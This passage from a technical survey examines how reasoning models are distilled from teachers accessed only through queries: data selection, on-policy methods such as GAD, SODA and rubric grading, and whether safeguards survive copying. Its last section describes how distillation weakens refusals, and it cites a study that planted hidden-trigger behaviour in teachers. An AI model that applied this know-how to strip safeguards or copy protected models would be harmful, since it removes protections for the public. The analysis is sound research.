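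### DeepSeek's distilled students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a base model. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, software checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. On AIME 2024, an American contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps. Further training made the text more readable and produced the finished model, R1.

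R1 shows its reasoning to users. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's replies averaged 711 tokens.

DeepSeek then collected 800,000 samples of R1's output and fine-tuned six open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained these students only by supervised fine-tuning on text, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the students solved in a single attempt.

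| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

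The smallest student solved three times as many mathematics problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming. GPQA's science questions require a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning, so the science result fits Tang and Yang's finding that skills transfer more easily than facts.

The students learned from text alone, so the results are a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could achieve with a model that shows its reasoning. Unlike a customer, DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could generate and curate as many samples as it liked without paying API prices or risking a ban. But the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how other groups soon began training small models on R1's traces too, mostly on mathematics and coding problems.

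### How many traces a student needs

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest method that would work. In *s1*, they used only 1,000 examples. They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and collected a reasoning trace and answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked the 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces.

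Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student, s1-32B, solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 26.7% before training. Gemini, the teacher, solved 60.0%. The student's GPQA score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

The researchers raised the student's AIME score further, to 56.7%, by making it reason for longer. Whenever it tried to stop, their software removed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the student first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after "Wait" and found three.

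The choice of questions seemed to matter a lot. The student scored 36.7% on AIME when trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, and 26.7%, no better than before training, when the 1,000 were spread evenly over subjects. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU hours instead of seven. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full set offers no substantial gain. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the full set's effect runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the interval extends only about two points either way.

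A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason during pre-training and that fine-tuning merely activates the ability. If so, a copier with a strong base model needs very little from the teacher, but less of the student's improvement comes from the teacher than it appears.

Bespoke Labs, a start-up, trained two Qwen models on 17,000 reasoning traces, and the results fit this explanation. *s1* reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 14.3% for the 7-billion-parameter student, compared with 15.0% for the same-sized Qwen model without any such training. The two evaluations differed, but that can hardly explain a gap of 49 points between the students. The larger model probably had much more ability for the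 training to activate.

The smaller model did improve with more data. Guha and colleagues' student models, also with seven billion parameters, scored 29.3% after training on 114,000 examples, 60.7% after about a million and 69.0% after 1.2 million. Data selection also improved along the way, so quantity doesn't account for the whole increase.

### Choosing the questions and the teacher

OpenThoughts is an open project to find out what makes good training data for reasoning. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time. In most, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

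The researchers tried 62 sources of questions. Using the two best sources of programming questions gave an average score of 41.3%, while mixing the 16 best gave 36.4%. Keeping the questions that another model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting answers to more questions, so a copier can build a large dataset from a fairly small set of good questions.

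QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, was the best teacher, even though R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students that learned mathematics from QwQ averaged 44.2% over the eight benchmarks, and those that learned from R1 averaged 41.6%. For programming data, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%. One possible reason is that QwQ and the student belong to the same model family, which may make QwQ's text easier for the student to imitate. Whatever the reason, a provider may not get much protection from guarding only its most capable model.

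The final dataset had 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science examples, all with answers from QwQ. Guha and colleagues report that their student, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by 15.3 points on AIME 2025 and by 20.5 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure depends heavily on the test setup. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under five points.

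### Wrong answers as training data

Many of the examples in these datasets contain wrong answers. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* dataset correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering the teacher's answers improves the student. They generated 63,200 answers, applied different filters, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The student averaged 61.4% on the mathematics benchmarks when they used a GPT model to check the answers to mathematics questions, and 64.8% when they discarded answers at random. No filter in any subject did clearly better than keeping everything.

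Many researchers take such results as evidence that the structure of a trace matters more than its correctness. They think the student mainly learns to break a problem into parts, check intermediate results and start again when something fails, which it can learn even from an attempt that ends in the wrong answer. Another filter in the same experiment suggests that form matters. Removing answers with long paragraphs left the student's mathematics score almost unchanged at 64.5%, but lowered its programming score from 14.9% to 5.7%.

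A solution with a wrong answer can have mostly correct steps, with one slip near the end, so these experiments don't show that a student can learn from nonsense. Filtering for correct answers also tends to remove hard questions, which make better training data, and this loss may cancel out the filter's benefit. A cleaner test would corrupt either the numbers or the order of the steps in correct traces. The result is still useful to someone copying a model, because they can train on questions whose answers they don't know.

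### Problems unlike the training set

Guha and colleagues trained some students on questions from a single subject and tested them on all three, which gives an idea of how far the training carries over to other subjects. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores, in per cent, before and after training on QwQ's answers.

| Training data | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
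| None | 17 | 46 | 29 |
| 31,600 programming examples | 30 | 59 | 45 |
| 31,600 mathematics examples | 11 | 72 | 53 |
| 1.2 million mixed examples | 43 | 84 | 63 |

Training on programming improved the student's performance in every subject, while training on mathematics greatly improved its science but made it worse at programming. Part of the science gain may be superficial. Before training, the student scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing. It may have known more science than this score reflects, but failed to reason before choosing an answer or to state its choice in a form the scoring software recognised.

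The researchers also set aside four benchmarks until the end of their experiments. The final student improved from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 2.0% to 42.7% on a university-run mathematics tournament from the same year. These problems were new, but of a kind the student had trained on. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. No model in the comparison scored above 12.7%, so the test was probably too hard to detect small improvements. Still, the scores provide no evidence that the 1.2 million reasoning traces gave the student broad expert knowledge.

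### Small students and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with three billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers, a problem they call the "small model learnability gap". These models did better when the training set combined long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's reasoning with a smaller model's.

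DeepSeek saw something similar when it tried reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra text to reason more accurately.

Small students can still learn some reasoning from a teacher. DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% on AIME 2024, though it trained on 800,000 samples and remained far behind the larger students. A small student seems to need more data or simpler traces, and may still fall well short of its teacher. This matters most to someone who wants a small model to run on a phone. A company copying a frontier model would presumably start with a much larger student.

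### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and compared the result with its distilled student of the same size.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
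|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation won on every benchmark and, according to DeepSeek, needed much less computing power. Part of the reason lies in how reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt $i$ in a group by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others:

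$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable. If every attempt fails, none has a positive $A_i$, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. A teacher's trace provides a worked attempt immediately, and a strong teacher's attempts are often right.

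The copier therefore avoids much of the search that the teacher's developer had to do. But someone still has to train the first model that can solve a new kind of problem, and DeepSeek adds that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It is harder to tell whether the student gains new abilities or just uses its old ones more reliably. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt will solve it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

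$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.02$ per attempt will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Training that raised $p$ to 0.7 would look like a new ability on the usual benchmarks, even though the base model could already find the solution. To tell whether the student has gained a new ability, researchers would need to find problems that the base model never solves in many attempts and check whether the student can solve them.

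Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over many attempts at each question, is a weaker test. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the untuned Qwen model couldn't catch up with s1-32B even with 64 votes per question. With 64 votes, DeepSeek's distilled student reached 83.3% on AIME, and the version trained by reinforcement learning reached 60.0%. These results show that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for distillation, but not that the abilities were new, because voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

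Tang and Yang's students clearly gained a skill they had lacked, but they did so in an artificial world and with the help of the teacher's probabilities. With real models and text alone, distillation probably both teaches new skills and activates existing ones. The small size of the *s1* dataset suggests that activation can account for a large share of the improvement.

### Learning from today's commercial models

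R1 and QwQ show their full reasoning, but most leading commercial models don't. Allouah and colleagues tested what a student model, Llama-3.2-3B, can learn from three of these models. They compared training on traces with training on questions and final answers alone. The table gives the student's percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
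|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the starting score of 0.76%, about ten correct answers out of 1,319, is suspiciously low. A base model can score close to zero simply because it continues the text instead of answering, or because it doesn't put its answer where the scoring software looks for it.

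The student trained on final answers could have learned the answer format too, but it gained less than three points, so the format alone probably explains little of the improvement. However, the traces also taught the student trained on them to write out its working first, and it may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic. One way to test this would be to put a few worked examples in the untuned model's prompt, a baseline the comparison doesn't include.

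Another result in the same paper suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on a frontier teacher. Allouah and colleagues also trained the Llama student on traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download. The student then scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly the same as with the commercial teachers. It seems to have learned mainly to work step by step, which any competent teacher can teach.

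On MATH, the student scored between one and five points higher with traces than with final answers alone. This doesn't show that harder mathematics is difficult to copy, because the student was in the size range where Li and colleagues found that long traces often don't help. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues also cut off the teacher's traces after 1,024 tokens, adding only a short continuation for the final answer. Under that limit, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MATH, compared with the 92.8% DeepSeek had measured on a 500-problem version of the test. If the same limit applied to the commercial teachers, the student may have trained on many unfinished solutions.

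Allouah and colleagues also trained a student on summaries of the traces. It learned less than it did from full traces but still improved noticeably, and answers alone were generally less useful. Providers that hide or shorten their models' reasoning therefore limit what a copier can learn but don't prevent learning altogether. A copier can also try to reconstruct the missing detail. In a 2026 study cited by Allouah and colleagues, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model to do this from summaries and answers, then trained students on the reconstructions.

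The same approach could extend to AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by running commands, editing files and reacting to the results. Researchers call a record of such a task a trajectory. When a coding agent works on a customer's computer, the customer can usually see its commands, edits and test results, even if the provider hides the reasoning between them. Allouah and colleagues list tool-use sequences and error corrections among the outputs that a copier could collect, but their experiments cover only mathematics.

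Training on contest problems may not be enough to produce a good coding agent. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and R1's additional training in reasoning raised the score on AIME, a math contest, from 39.2% to 79.8%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. A copier who wanted a coding agent would probably need trajectories from software work, along with the code and tools to recreate the tasks.

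## Using the teacher as a grader and critic

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns to predict each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a solution, it has to continue from a line the teacher would rarely have written, so its training barely covers what to do next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

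The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A student that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers will waste, on average, about 11 steps of a 50-step task and about 37 steps of a 100-step task. A student that recovered at once would waste half a step and one step, respectively. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) cites the general result, published by Ross and colleagues in 2011. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, the learner's total error can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. It grows only linearly with $T$ if the expert also advises on the situations the learner reaches.

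Chen and colleagues point out a second weakness. Fine-tuning shows the student good replies but never shows it which of its own behaviors to drop.

### Why on-policy training seemed to need probabilities

On-policy training addresses both weaknesses by giving the student feedback on its own text. In the standard version, that feedback is the probability the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote. Training then makes the student more likely to write tokens with a high teacher probability and less likely to write the others.

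Query access doesn't include those probabilities. Asking the teacher to answer the same prompt doesn't supply them either, because the teacher will write a different answer, which doesn't directly show how likely it was to write the student's. Even with full access, the two models' probabilities are hard to compare if they split text into different tokens, as they may.

But a copier can still compare the student's reply with the teacher's, or ask the teacher to grade the student's work. Several methods now do one or the other.

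### Training a discriminator

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. For a prompt $x$, the discriminator $D$ gives a score to the teacher's reply $y_T$ and another to the student's reply $y_S$. The student $G$ and the discriminator then play a game with opposite aims:

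$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_S)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the discriminator has correctly identified the teacher's reply. If the teacher's reply scores 2 and the student's scores 0, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The discriminator is trained to lower the loss, and the student is trained to raise it by writing replies that score well.

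Training starts with a warm-up in which the student gets one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' replies apart. Then the student writes eight replies to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. The student learns from the scores by the same group comparison DeepSeek used for R1, and the discriminator trains on the new replies.

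The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its flaws after about 300 steps and produced replies of up to 1,300 tokens.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what a perfect discriminator would learn. Writing $q$ for the teacher's probability of a whole reply and $p$ for the student's, its score would be

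$$D^*(x,y) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt and drops out of the group comparison. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The teacher gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the student gives them 20% and 80%. The scores will then differ by $\log 16$, or about 2.77, in favour of the reply the teacher prefers.

The log-ratio in this formula, averaged over the student's own replies, is minus the reverse KL divergence, the measure Tang and Yang used with full access to their teacher's probabilities. So enough text can in principle replace the probabilities, but the discriminator only estimates the ratio, and it gives one number per reply instead of one per token. GAD probably also shares the weakness Tang and Yang found, because the discriminator can't score a fact the student never states. The warm-up may make up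 for some of this.

### Using the student's old replies as bad examples

Chen and colleagues' method, SODA, replaces the discriminator with a fixed set of examples. The copier first collects the untrained student's reply to each prompt and pairs it with the teacher's. After a short warm-up on the teacher's replies, the student trains on the pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation. Its loss for one pair is

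$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_T \mid x)}{p_w(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_S \mid x)}{p_w(y_S \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_w$ is the student's distribution just after the warm-up and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the student to it. The loss falls when the teacher's reply becomes more probable than it was after the warm-up, or when the student's old reply becomes less so. All the probabilities in the formula come from the student, which the copier owns. Chen and colleagues call the method semi-on-policy, because the bad examples are the student's own but don't change as it improves.

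Both papers used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o scored each reply out of ten against its own reply, and a result of 50 means the two were equal. The table shows results on held-out prompts from the chat collection used for training.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
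| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, so two of the students seem to have matched or nearly matched it. But if GPT-4o gives its own reply 8 out of 10, the teacher's score corresponds to about 8.6 and the untrained 7B student's to about 7.6. A test that separates those two models by only one mark can't show whether a copy has the teacher's abilities. GAD also made replies longer, and judges may favour length. Qwen 7B's replies averaged 414 tokens on these prompts, compared with 329 for the teacher's. Human annotators did prefer the GAD students to the fine-tuned ones more than half the time in almost every comparison.

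Ma and colleagues repeated the GAD experiment with three other judges. GAD's average advantage over fine-tuning was between 0.1 and 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. They gained another one to two points by taking half the discriminator's examples from the student's earlier replies, so that the discriminator could still detect old faults.

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, though Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the earlier paper instead of running it again. SODA took about four hours on eight H100 chips, compared with about 40 for GAD. When they used a different model's replies as the bad examples instead of the student's own, the scores fell by about a point. Collecting fresh replies from the student partway through training also lowered the scores, perhaps because the improved student's replies were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.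 For the same reason, Chen and colleagues don't expect SODA to suit very large students.

Neither method needs to query the teacher during training. Ma and colleagues used 192,014 GPT-5-Chat replies that the GAD researchers had released, and made no queries of their own. Closing a copier's account therefore can't stop on-policy training on replies the copier has already saved.

### Turning the teacher's answers into a marking scheme

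The student can learn from a single score how good a reply was, but not what was wrong with it. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, first released in May 2026, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. Their student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and their teacher was GPT-5.2-chat.

For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student makes eight attempts. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes between four and twelve criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5, aimed at things its own answers do well and the student's do badly. In a separate step, the teacher marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion without seeing its own answers. Attempt $i$ earns the reward

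$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_{i,k}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The group comparison then updates the student.

One problem was to find when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because $n^3+3n^2+2n = n(n+1)(n+2)$ is always even, which makes the full expression odd. One attempt factorised the expression but missed the general argument. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Under a rubric of five criteria with a total weight of 22, the first attempt scored 17 (0.77) and the second scored 5 (0.23). When the teacher instead gave each attempt one overall grade, the first got 0.70 and the second got 0.55, so the invented derivation was penalised much less than under the rubric.

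Hong and colleagues compared the rubric with GAD, with a single overall grade, and with OVD, an earlier method that has the teacher score attempts in words. The table gives the percentage scores with the student's long reasoning mode ("thinking") switched off. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, HealthBench covers medical conversations, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

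| Benchmark | Before | GAD | OVD | Overall grade | Rubric | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 57.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 78.7 |
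| HealthBench | 83.3 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 85.2 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 94.4 |

The rubric scored highest on every test, with gains of 21 to 41 points in mathematics. Most of that gain came from having a capable grader, since a single overall grade did nearly as well. It trailed the rubric by 2.5 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem out of 30. GAD did badly, possibly because its discriminator could tell a weak student's solutions from the teacher's so easily that it gave all the attempts similarly low scores.

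Outside mathematics, the student hardly changed. For GPQA, Hong and colleagues ran separate training on 20,000 science questions, but the student gained less than a point on a test where the teacher led it by 43 points. The small gain therefore wasn't due to training on the wrong subject. Missing knowledge can't fully explain it either, because the student scored 53.6% before training when thinking was switched on.

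### What the student could already do

With thinking mode on, the untrained student scored 70.4% on AIME 2024, higher than the rubric-trained student scored with it off. Much of the 41-point gain may therefore have come from the student learning to use, with thinking mode off, an ability it already had. When Hong and colleagues trained and tested the student with thinking mode on, the rubric added 5 to 9 points on the four mathematics tests and less than 2 points on the others.

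The result looks similar for a different student, Gemma 3 4B, which started much lower and improved from an average of 6.9% to 8.4% on the four mathematics tests.

The rubrics didn't depend much on the teacher's answers either. When the teacher wrote its criteria from the question alone, the student reached 60.8% on AIME 2024. Adding the teacher's answers gave 61.4%, and adding the student's attempts as well gave the full 65.0%. A rubric based on the attempts and only one teacher answer gave 47.1%, far worse than the rubric written from the question alone. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that criteria drawn from a single solution penalise other valid methods.

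The experiment has no baseline in which the student is trained only by checking its answers with software, without GPT-5.2-chat. A copier could have done this because the training problems came with known answers. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much the teacher contributed. The rubric method would be more valuable on tasks where software can't check the answer, but Hong and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

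Unlike GAD and SODA, this method needs the teacher throughout training, because the rubrics depend on the student's latest attempts. If each attempt takes one marking call, a pass through 17,000 problems requires about 220,000 calls. Hong and colleagues estimate the API cost at $1,500. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in a similar way, which a later section covers.

### Rubrics compared with probabilities

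Hong and colleagues also compared the rubric with methods that use the teacher's probabilities. For this comparison they switched to an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and kept the same student and mathematics problems. The standard probability-based method rewards the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and a variant called ExOPD strengthens that reward.

| Method | Teacher output used | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
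|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning | text | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| Standard on-policy | probabilities | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| ExOPD | probabilities | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Rubric | text | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| Teacher itself | – | 76.3 | 56.5 |

The rubric method matched the standard method's best AIME 2024 score with 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400, and in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4.

The likely reason is that a probability measures how typical a solution is of the teacher, not whether it's right. To test this, Hong and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one. The rubric did so 90% of the time and the teacher's probability only 35%, which is worse than chance. But those figures come from attempts by students trained with the rubric, whose wording had moved away from the teacher's. On the untrained student's attempts, the rubric's lead was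 much smaller, at 86% to 66%.

The comparison may understate how well training with probabilities can work, because ExOPD's developers had also reported higher scores for the same student, though with different training data and test settings. Someone with access to probabilities could also use a rubric. Still, the result shows that withholding probabilities doesn't rule out effective on-policy training. A later section covers what access to probabilities adds to the risk.

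### Correcting a web agent in its own style

Exposure bias matters most for agents, whose tasks can run to dozens of steps. In October 2026, Ishmam and Marino reported a method for training small agents that operate a web browser. At each step, the agent writes its thoughts, a plan and a note to itself, then takes one action, such as clicking a button.

The student first imitates successful runs by the teacher, GPT-5.5, then attempts the training tasks alone. For each failure, the teacher finds the first wrong step and rewrites it and every later step, each time working from the page the student saw. This gives the student corrections for situations it encounters in its own attempts.

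The corrections had a drawback, however. GPT-5.5's text was several times as surprising to the student as its own. Ishmam and Marino measured the difference per token as

$$\Pi = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i \log p(y^*_i \mid h, y^*_{<i}) + \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})$$

where $y^*$ is the teacher's correction, $y$ is the student's original text and $h$ is what the student had seen so far. Fine-tuning minimises this same kind of surprise. A token to which the student gives a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the loss, while one at 50% adds 0.7. Training therefore concentrates on whatever looks most foreign, and here that was the wording of the thoughts and plans. The corrected actions, which actually fixed the failures, accounted for only a few per cent of the loss.

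Ishmam and Marino gave the teacher three samples of the student's writing and told it to match the style without changing its decisions. They also changed the loss to give more weight to sentences that made the right action more likely, and to keep the student's reasoning close to its earlier habits. The table gives success rates for a student with four billion parameters on TimeWarp, a set of tasks on copies of websites from different periods.

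| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's runs | 29.8% |
| Teacher's corrections in the teacher's style | 33.0% |
| Teacher's corrections in the student's style | 41.1% |
| Teacher's corrections, reworded by the student | 25.9% |

Keeping to the student's style gained 8.1 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Having the student reword the corrections made things worse, apparently because it damaged the reasoning. The teacher's style, which the imitation models of 2023 picked up easily, can make it harder for a small agent to learn the teacher's decisions. This may also help explain why Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ than with R1.

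The choice of teacher mattered too. The student reached 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections and 26.9% when a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did. GPT-5.5 itself completed 70.9% of the tasks, far more than the best student. On live websites, every student Ishmam and Marino tested succeeded less than 8% of the time.

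## Whether safeguards and hidden traits pass to the copy

A student model may or may not learn to refuse the requests its teacher refuses. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The post gives no measurements to support this. Part of the claim is true by definition, because some safeguards aren't in the model.

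### Safeguards outside the model

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Model-level safeguards are mainly refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. System-level safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs.

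A student model cannot inherit the system-level safeguards, because the classifiers and the monitoring used to detect and ban suspicious accounts run on the provider's servers. Stealing the original weights would not copy these safeguards either.

How much protection this removes depends on how much the provider relied on it. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's risk control system cut the model's rate of unsafe replies from over 20% to around 10%. It also made the service refuse more requests. So even without distillation, anyone who runs R1 from the published weights gets a noticeably less safe model than DeepSeek's customers do.

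### Refusals in the training data

A student can learn refusals like any other text. If the copier keeps the teacher's refusals in the training data, fine-tuning on them makes the student more likely to refuse similar requests. But someone who wants a coding model mostly asks about code, so the collected replies may contain hardly any refusals, and the copier can delete those few. The student is then left with whatever tendency to refuse it had at the start, which is little or none for a pre-trained base model and usually some for a model already tuned to follow instructions.

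Distillation can also weaken a student's refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at the tasks but more willing to help with harmful requests. The effect was stronger with some prompt templates (the fixed text placed around each request) than with others. A copier could therefore weaken a student's refusals without sending the teacher a harmful prompt. The experiments used only LoRA and relied on automated judges, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

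*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested an extreme case by giving teachers a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared in a prompt. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits could pick up substantially more. An ordinary refusal should generalise better than a response to an arbitrary trigger, because it depends on what the request means. But in both cases, the copier's data contains a refusal only if some prompt provoked one.

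### Refusal rates of DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek's distilled models are the most convenient test, because anyone can download them and DeepSeek trained them on R1's text alone. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. The test it used, CHiSafetyBench, includes risky questions in Chinese that a model should refuse. The table gives the percentage of these questions each model refused and the percentage of its replies that were harmful.

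| Size and family | Refused, instruct model | Refused, student | Harmful, instruct model | Harmful, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 60.7 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

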